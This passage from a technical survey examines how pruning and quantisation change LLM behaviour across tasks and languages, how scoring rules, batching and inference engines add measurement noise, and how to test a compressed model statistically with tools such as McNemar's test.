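Removing larger structures does more damage for the same number of weights. For Llama-3.1-8B at 50% sparsity, *NIRVANA* (2025) reports a perplexity of 30.2 with unstructured SparseGPT and 48.9 with its own structured method. A 2:4 method did best, at 12.2, but only after training on 2 billion tokens, while the structured method took less than two seconds. The differences therefore reflect both the pruning pattern and the effort spent, and the setup is not the same as the one used for the table.

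*Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) also found that removing one or two whole layers hurt two reasoning models far more than removing a similar share of their individual weights (unstructured pruning). The tests covered competition maths and graduate-level science. At every limit set on answer length, the best result came from the original model or one with unstructured pruning.

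### What repair after pruning restores

Local reconstruction needs much less data and time than retraining the whole model. For Llama-3-8B with half its weights removed, Wagner and colleagues needed 2,048 text samples and 1.4 hours on one GPU to reach 58.2% accuracy. Retraining with a small set of extra weights needed 131,072 samples and 19 hours to reach 58.1%.

The repair works less well when it treats each matrix separately. In Llama-3-8B with 2:4 pruning, repairing one matrix at a time gave a perplexity of 19.2, while repairing the attention and MLP parts of each block as whole units gave 10.7. Both methods reproduced the output of individual matrices about equally well, but much larger errors built up across the model when the matrices were repaired separately. This agrees with the finding that small errors within each layer of a quantised model can still become large by the last layer.

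The choice of which weights to remove also matters less after repair. With 2:4 pruning, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 41.2% using magnitude pruning and 59.2% using Wanda, but after repair it scored 61.5% with either method. In the smallest model tested, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Wanda still led by 3.8 points after repair.

These are mostly multiple-choice scores, and the calibration data was web text. The scores don't show whether repair restores performance on code or maths. When Shrestha and colleagues retrained models after removing layers, code and maths recovered less well than multiple-choice scores.

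### Languages and human raters

Compression can also damage the same model more in some languages than in others. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad study of this. It tested four multilingual models of 8 to 103 billion weights in up to 23 languages. Performance usually fell more in languages that don't use the Latin script. With one simple 4-bit method, the largest model's average score across three kinds of test fell by 0.7% in Latin-script languages and 1.9% in the others.

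Maths scores fell most. A 35-billion-parameter model with 4-bit GPTQ weights lost 2.2% of its score on school maths in English and 13.1% on average in five other languages. Losses also tended to be larger in languages with less text online, especially at 4 bits. The developers haven't published how much training text the models had in each language, so the researchers estimated it from a public collection of web text.

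In the study, native speakers compared how the 103-billion-parameter model and its 4-bit GPTQ copy answered 150 demanding prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. In Japanese, automatic tests showed a drop of 1.7%, while the human ratings showed a drop of 16.0%. In French, the drops were 0.3% and 16.6%.

The two kinds of percentage measure different things. The human figure is a change in win rate relative to 50%, so a drop of 16% means that the compressed copy won 42% of the comparisons and the original 58%, not that the copy's answers were 16% worse. A slight but consistent difference in quality could change the win rate a lot and hardly affect a benchmark score.

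The figures for single languages are also uncertain. With 150 comparisons, chance can move a win rate by about 8 points in either direction, so 42% is barely distinguishable from 50%. The 8-bit copy lost almost nothing on automatic tests, but its ratings ranged from a 12.0% drop in Korean to a 7.4% gain in Japanese. On an easier set of prompts, raters slightly preferred the 4-bit copy's Japanese answers.

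The average over French, Spanish, Japanese and Korean is stronger evidence. It fell by 10.5%, which corresponds to a win rate of about 45% over 600 comparisons. People noticed damage that the automatic tests largely missed, but about equally in languages with and without Latin script. English also fell by 7.4%. The ratings therefore support the claim about hidden damage better than the claim about scripts.

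Later work has mostly used automatic scores. In *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, Marie and Fujita (2025) tested five models on translation between English and 55 other languages or regional varieties. When Llama-3.1-8B was quantised with NF4, its score fell by 0.3 points for French-to-English translation and 1.5 for Japanese-to-English, but by 7.7 for Bengali-to-English and 9.7 for Malayalam-to-English. A 2-bit copy of Qwen3-8B lost about 2 points when translating from English into French or Japanese, and about 17 into Bengali or Malayalam. The scores aren't calibrated to be comparable across languages, but that alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

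By contrast, *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found no extra harm in languages other than English in GGUF copies of Llama 3.3 70B. This conflicts less with Marie and Fujita's results than it seems to, because they also found that large models lose little at 4 bits in most languages and that GGUF did the least damage of the four methods they compared.

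Studies disagree about whether calibration data in languages other than English helps. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) reports that a multilingual sample gave the lowest perplexity in tests with GPTQ and AWQ on two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. Marie and Fujita calibrated a GGUF copy of a model on Bengali instead of English and found differences of at most 0.2 points at 4 bits, although Bengali helped at 2 bits. The compression method may explain part of the disagreement, because GPTQ fits the weights to the sample, while the GGUF method uses the sample only to decide which weights to round most carefully.

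Correcting a model after quantisation can also improve perplexity much more than accuracy. Thomas added a small set of extra weights for each language to two 3-bit models. Quantisation had raised these models' perplexity two to four times as much in other languages as in English. For languages with non-Latin scripts, the extra weights reversed 70 to 83% of the rise in perplexity but recovered only 17 to 28% of the lost accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU.

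## How much of a measured change comes from the test itself?

A benchmark score depends on the model, but also on the scoring rule and on the software that runs the model. If either of these treats the compressed model differently from the original, the difference looks like damage from compression. Abbas and colleagues write this as

measured change = true change + change in the test's error

Suppose a program measures how often a model refuses harmful requests by searching its replies for phrases such as "I can't help". The original model refuses 60% of requests and the program detects 80% of those refusals, so it reports 48%. If compression lowers the true rate to 50%, the program reports 40%, a drop of 8 points instead of 10. If compression instead leaves the true rate at 60% but changes the wording so that the program detects only 70% of refusals, it reports 42%, a drop of 6 points even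 though the model refuses as often as before.

More generally, let π be the true rate, s the share of real refusals that the test recognises and c the share of other replies that it correctly leaves out. The test reports

m = s × π + (1 − c) × (1 − π)

If s and c are the same for both models, then

measured change = (s + c − 1) × true change

For any test better than chance, the factor in brackets is greater than 0 and at most 1. If the test's error stays constant under compression, it can therefore make a change look smaller, but it can't reverse the change's direction or produce an apparent change where there is none. Both can happen if the error changes with compression.

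Abbas and colleagues found such errors in their own refusal test. Its first version missed refusals that were written with a curly apostrophe or came after a long introduction. The corrected test recorded a 4.7-point fall in refusals across eight small models at 4 bits. An estimate based on labels from two people also showed a fall in refusals, but a smaller one of 3.6 points, and put the rise in harmful answers at 2.6 points. This estimate assumes that the test's mistakes were equally common at every precision, and 100 labelled replies were too few to check that.

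### One model and four scoring rules

Whether a model seems to improve or get worse can even depend on the scoring rule. Abbas and colleagues quantised SmolLM2-1.7B to NF4 and tested it on 2,000 questions from HaluEval, where the model chooses between a correct answer and a made-up one. They scored the same questions in four ways.

| Scoring rule | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|
| Full text of each answer, average log-probability per token | +9.8 |
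| Full text of each answer, total log-probability | +0.8 |
| Option letter, answers in the published order | −13.6 |
| Option letter, averaged over both orders | −7.3 |

All the changes except +0.8 were statistically significant. Total log-probability favours short answers because every extra token lowers it. Averaging over tokens removes that advantage. Letter scoring is also affected by any bias towards an answer's position. HaluEval's published order always puts the correct answer first, so a model whose bias towards the first option weakens will seem to lose knowledge. The two letter results imply a change of only about −1 point with the order reversed.

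Small models can have an extreme preference for one answer position. The full-precision SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% when the correct answer came first and 0.5% when it came second. Quantisation to NF4 made five of the eight models pick the first option more often and the other three pick it less often.

Across 64 comparisons between a quantised model and its original, the changes measured by scoring answer letters and by scoring full answer text had a rank correlation of only 0.10. Random noise would keep the correlation below 1 even if both methods measured the same change. From random halves of each question set, Abbas and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.70 for full-text scoring and 0.84 for letter scoring, so the highest correlation they could expect was √(0.70 × 0.84), or about 0.77. Averaging over every order of the options raised the correlation only to 0.13, so a preference for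 certain option positions doesn't explain most of the disagreement.

For small models, the study recommends full-text scoring under more than one rule for answer length, and accepting an effect only if the rules agree. Ten changes were significant under the per-token average, but only one remained significant, in the same direction, under both other full-text rules. Small models often can't use lettered options properly, so lettered and full-text formats may agree better in larger models, which the study didn't test.

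### Answers that depend on the batch

Software usually processes requests in batches, and with LLM.int8() a model's answer can depend on which other requests are in the batch. In six of the small models, rearranging the batches changed 0.8 to 6.4% of the 8-bit answers and at most 0.6% of the 16-bit ones. Repeating the same arrangement changed no answers. In each model, rearranging the batches changed 57 to 119% as many 8-bit answers as quantising the model from 16 to 8 bits did.

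The shape of a batch affects the order in which the GPU adds numbers, which slightly changes the results. Rounding activations can magnify these differences. A value 0.4999 steps above zero rounds to zero, while one at 0.5001 rounds up to a full step. When Abbas and colleagues kept the activations at 16 bits, the batch effect fell to the level seen in the full-precision model. NF4, which rounds only the weights, was also stable. Batching may therefore explain part of the gap that Dutta and colleagues found between the flip rates of LLM.int8() and GPTQ with 8-bit weights, although they tested much larger models.

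An average can stay stable while individual answers change. Shuffling the order of 520 harmful requests left 92% of SmolLM2-1.7B's 16-bit replies identical, but only 4% of its 8-bit replies. The refusal label changed for 35 of the 8-bit replies. Yet the refusal rate rose by a similar amount from 16 to 8 bits in both orders, 9.2 points in the original and 10.0 in the shuffled one.

### The noise floor for single decisions

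To judge how many changes compression causes, researchers need a noise floor, the number of answers that change without compression. Blagojevich and Sunderland measured one on 2,400 of their public questions, 200 from each of 12 tasks. They ran models with 9 and 27 billion weights in three engines, the programs that load a model and compute its answers. The table shows how many decisions changed, with percentages in brackets. In the quantised rows, both versions ran in the same engine.

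| What changed | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, BF16 | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, BF16 | 0 | 4 (0.17) |
| Restart of vLLM, FP8 | 5 (0.21) | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, NVFP4 | 20 (0.83) | 22 (0.92) |
| Engine, transformers to llama.cpp | 6 (0.25) | 16 (0.67) |
| Engine, transformers to vLLM | 8 (0.33) | 13 (0.54) |
| Batch size, 1 to 8 | 8 (0.33) | 15 (0.62) |
| Kernel (low-level GPU routine) | 10 (0.42) | 14 (0.58) |
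| Quantisation to Q8_0 | 21 (0.88) | 25 (1.04) |
| Quantisation to FP8 | 51 (2.12) | 39 (1.62) |
| Quantisation to Q4_K_M | 139 (5.79) | 84 (3.50) |
| Quantisation to NVFP4 | 139 (5.79) | 136 (5.67) |

The 4-bit formats changed 3.8 to 7 times as many decisions as the largest source of noise did, and FP8 changed 1.8 to 2.6 times as many. Blagojevich and Sunderland had wrongly predicted that FP8 would stay within restart noise and that changing engines would matter at least as much as 8-bit quantisation.

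Q8_0 changed only slightly more answers than the largest source of noise, which was restarting NVFP4. But NVFP4 ran in a different engine. Q8_0 ran in llama.cpp, where a restarted BF16 model reproduced every answer exactly. Most of Q8_0's 21 and 25 changes are therefore probably real effects of quantisation, though too few to matter for many uses.

The restart figures are the least certain part of the table. After a third start, the 27-billion-weight NVFP4 copy differed from its second run on 4 decisions and from its first on 22. Restarting changed which close decisions flipped but had little effect on how many, as the three runs differed from the original model on 137, 139 and 137 decisions.

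These results come from one family of models on one machine. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (Lu and Ni, 2026) reports a similar contrast in Qwen3-8B, measured by KL divergence. Changing the order of additions in vLLM produced a divergence of 0.17 to 0.22 nats per 768-token sequence. Rounding the model's weights to 4 bits produced 29.7 nats on continuations of only 256 tokens. vLLM can remove the noise by fixing the order of additions, but in that mode it ran at 0.55 times the normal throughput.

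### More noise in longer answers

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on six benchmarks, some of which require written answers, in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. Rerunning the BF16 model switched 1.3% of the results between right and wrong. Changing the inference engine, the number of GPUs or the type of GPU switched 2.4 to 2.8%. Storing the weights in 8 bits switched 4.5%, rounding activations to 8 bits as well switched 7.5 to 8.7%, and storing only the weights in 4 bits switched 12.6%.

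*The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) reports that changing only the inference engine, the software that runs the model, moved scores by up to 16.6 points. The study compared several engines using the same 16-bit weights, prompts and GPU, with greedy decoding and one request at a time. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% on GSM8K in the transformers library but 61.9% in Ollama, a program for running models locally, and 27% of the answers differed between the two.

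That extreme gap isn't typical: llama.cpp, SGLang and vLLM all scored within 0.3 points of transformers on the same test. Pape and colleagues attribute such gaps to both small numerical differences and different default settings, but a gap confined to one or two engines more likely comes from the defaults. Someone who tests the original model in transformers and a compressed copy in Ollama could still mistake the gap for severe damage from compression.

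An inference engine can also have a bug that affects only the compressed model. A 4-bit copy of Llama-3.3-70B scored 17.7% in vLLM, compared with 57.2% for the original. Kübler and colleagues spot-checked the copy in the Transformers library, found a much smaller loss and concluded that vLLM probably had a bug.

On this evidence, the changes caused by 4-bit quantisation are much larger than the noise, as are those caused by FP8 when the original and quantised models run in the same engine. Changes from 8-bit weights alone are closer to the noise level. With LLM.int8(), an experimenter can separate the effects of quantisation and batching only by fixing the batches. Small differences in accuracy need a statistical test, and differences between scores from two engines are weak evidence about the effects of compression.

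### A test for a compressed model

A fair test changes only the weights and any rounding that belongs to the compressed format. The original and compressed models should answer the same questions in the same engine, with the same prompts, kernels, batches and scoring rule. A tester who saves every option's probability and every written answer can rescore them later under another rule. The parts of the test below detect different kinds of damage, and a tester with little time can skip those that take longest.

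| Part | What it can catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Second run of both models after a restart | Changes that happen without compression | A few thousand short answers per model |
| Flips on multiple-choice questions | Changed answers behind a steady average | None beyond the two runs |
| Total variation on a fixed text | Shifts in probability, including those too small to change an answer | One pass of each model over the text, plus storage |
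| Closed-book questions, including rare facts | Facts the model no longer produces | 1,000 to 2,000 short answers |
| Open generation | Wrong steps, repetition and unfinished answers | Hundreds or thousands of tokens per answer |
| Retrieval and questions at several input lengths | Losses that appear only in long texts | Most of the computation |

The second run of the original model shows how much results vary when the model is unchanged. The compressed model also needs a second run, because restarts changed up to 22 decisions in NVFP4 but at most 4 in BF16. Blagojevich and Sunderland suggest repeating the run more than once and reporting the pair of runs that differ most.

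Calculating total variation requires the original model's probabilities at each position of the text. With a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, these take up about 485 kilobytes per position, or roughly 500 gigabytes for a million positions. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Displacement Is Not Direction* that storing only the 60 most probable tokens takes 480 bytes per position. Felicio found that keeping 64 tokens and combining the rest into one total understated total variation by a median of 0.1%. Felicio also advises computing the final logits in 32 bits, because in 16 bits the two leading tokens were exactly tied at a median of 1.2% of positions, and which of them ranks first can then change for no meaningful reason.

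For the closed-book part, a tester can find rare facts as Sathyanarayanan and Xu did, by choosing questions that the original model answers correctly and other models don't. Because the original got all these questions right, a compressed model can only match it or do worse on them. The second run of the original shows how many correct answers would be lost without compression. Measuring the net change in accuracy still requires the full question set, including the questions the original got wrong.

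Open-generation tests should use tasks close to the intended use, with a token limit high enough for the original model to finish. Recording the length of each answer and whether it ended properly helps separate wrong reasoning from loops. Scoring each answer with both a strict format check and a looser search for the correct answer shows whether the compressed model got the answer wrong or only the format.

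Long inputs account for most of the tokens the model has to read. Testing 100 hidden facts at each of 8,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens requires reading about 23 million tokens, while 2,000 short questions of 200 tokens each require 0.4 million. A smaller first check uses only the shortest and longest inputs. Either way, the tester should report each length separately.

Artificial retrieval tests also need to be paired with tests on real documents. Sathyanarayanan and Xu compared pairs of settings and found that a test with random tokens was worse than perplexity at predicting which setting lost more closed-book accuracy. Its prediction was correct in only 27 of 34 pairs. With 4-bit activations at their best settings, three models lost 8 to 15% of their score on questions about documents of up to 8,000 tokens.

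### Is the drop in accuracy real?

McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, checks whether a drop in accuracy is larger than chance would explain. It uses only the questions on which exactly one of the two models is right. Suppose the original and a compressed copy answer 2,000 questions with these results:

| | Compressed copy right | Compressed copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
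| Original right | 1,240 | 60 |
| Original wrong | 36 | 664 |

1. The original gets 1,300 questions right (65.0%) and the copy 1,276 (63.8%), a drop of 1.2 points.
2. The 1,904 questions where both are right or both wrong don't affect the difference, so the test ignores them.
3. That leaves 96 flips, 60 for the worse and 36 for the better. If compression did no net harm, each would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss.
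4. The chance of 60 or more heads in 96 tosses is about 0.9%. This is below the usual 5% threshold, so the drop is unlikely to be luck.

McNemar's original version uses the statistic

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 36)² / 96 = 6.0

where b is the number of losses and c the number of gains. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level for a change in either direction. Kübler and colleagues prefer the exact coin-toss calculation in one direction, because a tester usually wants to know only whether the copy got worse.

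Treating the two scores as separate samples gives the drop a standard error of about 1.5 points, too large to detect a change of 1.2. Pairing the answers by question reduces the standard error to √96 / 2,000, or about 0.5 points. If the 96 flips had split 50 to 46, the drop would have been only 0.2 points, and the test would have shown no evidence of harm even though the same number of answers changed.

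On Blagojevich and Sunderland's full set of questions, the test shows no sign of net harm to the 27-billion-weight Q4_K_M copy, which had 436 losses and 430 gains. But the 9-billion-weight Q4_K_M copy had 527 losses and 413 gains, and chance would produce such an excess of losses about once in 10,000 tests.

The size of the test should depend on the smallest drop worth finding. From the formula that Kübler and colleagues give for the test's power, an 80% chance of detecting a real drop requires about

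N = 6.2 × p / δ²

questions, where p is the flip rate and δ the drop in accuracy, both as fractions. With 5% flips, a 1-point drop needs about 3,100 questions and a half-point drop about 12,400. More flips with the same drop call for more questions, because the gains and losses add noise.

Questions that never flip take compute to run but give no information about the drop. Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with a little randomness in its choice of tokens. It answered 5,604 of them correctly every time or wrongly every time. The remaining questions included 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit weights. The ten extra runs are worthwhile only for someone who plans to test many compressed copies. The score on the remaining questions also no longer shows the model's overall accuracy.

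Running separate tests for facts, writing and each input length also increases the risk of a false alarm. With five independent tests at the 5% level, a harmless copy fails at least one 23% of the time. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, to 1% each, brings that risk back to about 5%.

### Disagreement over the best single number

In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) favour total variation because it has a fixed range and, unlike KL divergence, can't be dominated by very unlikely tokens. In one of their 4-bit models, accuracy on PIQA fell from 68.9% to 68.7% while 4.8% of the results flipped and total variation was 0.56. The last two figures are so far apart because they measure different outputs. Qamar and colleagues calculated total variation from the first token after the prompt, over the whole vocabulary, but scored accuracy from the full text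 of the two options. Much of the probability may have moved between tokens that begin neither option.

Felicio, who measured total variation and flips on the same tokens, also favours total variation for comparing separate reports. But if both models are available, counting flips on the real task is more direct and takes no more work than calculating a divergence.

Kübler and colleagues object to using the flip rate as the test of quality. An FP8 copy of Llama-3.1-8B flipped 8.7% of the results without losing accuracy, while another version, with 8-bit attention and an 8-bit KV cache, flipped 9.0% and lost 0.79 points. A limit of 5% flips would reject both, although only one was measurably worse. They therefore look at the share of flips that turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

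Nikolić and colleagues raise a similar objection to KL divergence. They compared 69 quantised versions of two models and found that higher divergence went with lower benchmark scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86. Among the 33 versions closest to the originals, the correlations shrank to 0.00 and −0.24, neither significant. Perplexity and the share of unchanged top tokens did no better. KL divergence still tracked how many results had changed, but not whether they had improved.

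These groups of near-original versions had only 17 and 16 members, and their scores differed little, so the lack of correlation may be partly because the versions were about equally good. The finding is compatible with Sathyanarayanan and Xu's success in ranking settings by perplexity, because their settings caused clear damage. Nikolić and colleagues also found KL divergence useful among damaged models, and they recommend using it to discard bad versions and then running the intended task on those that remain.
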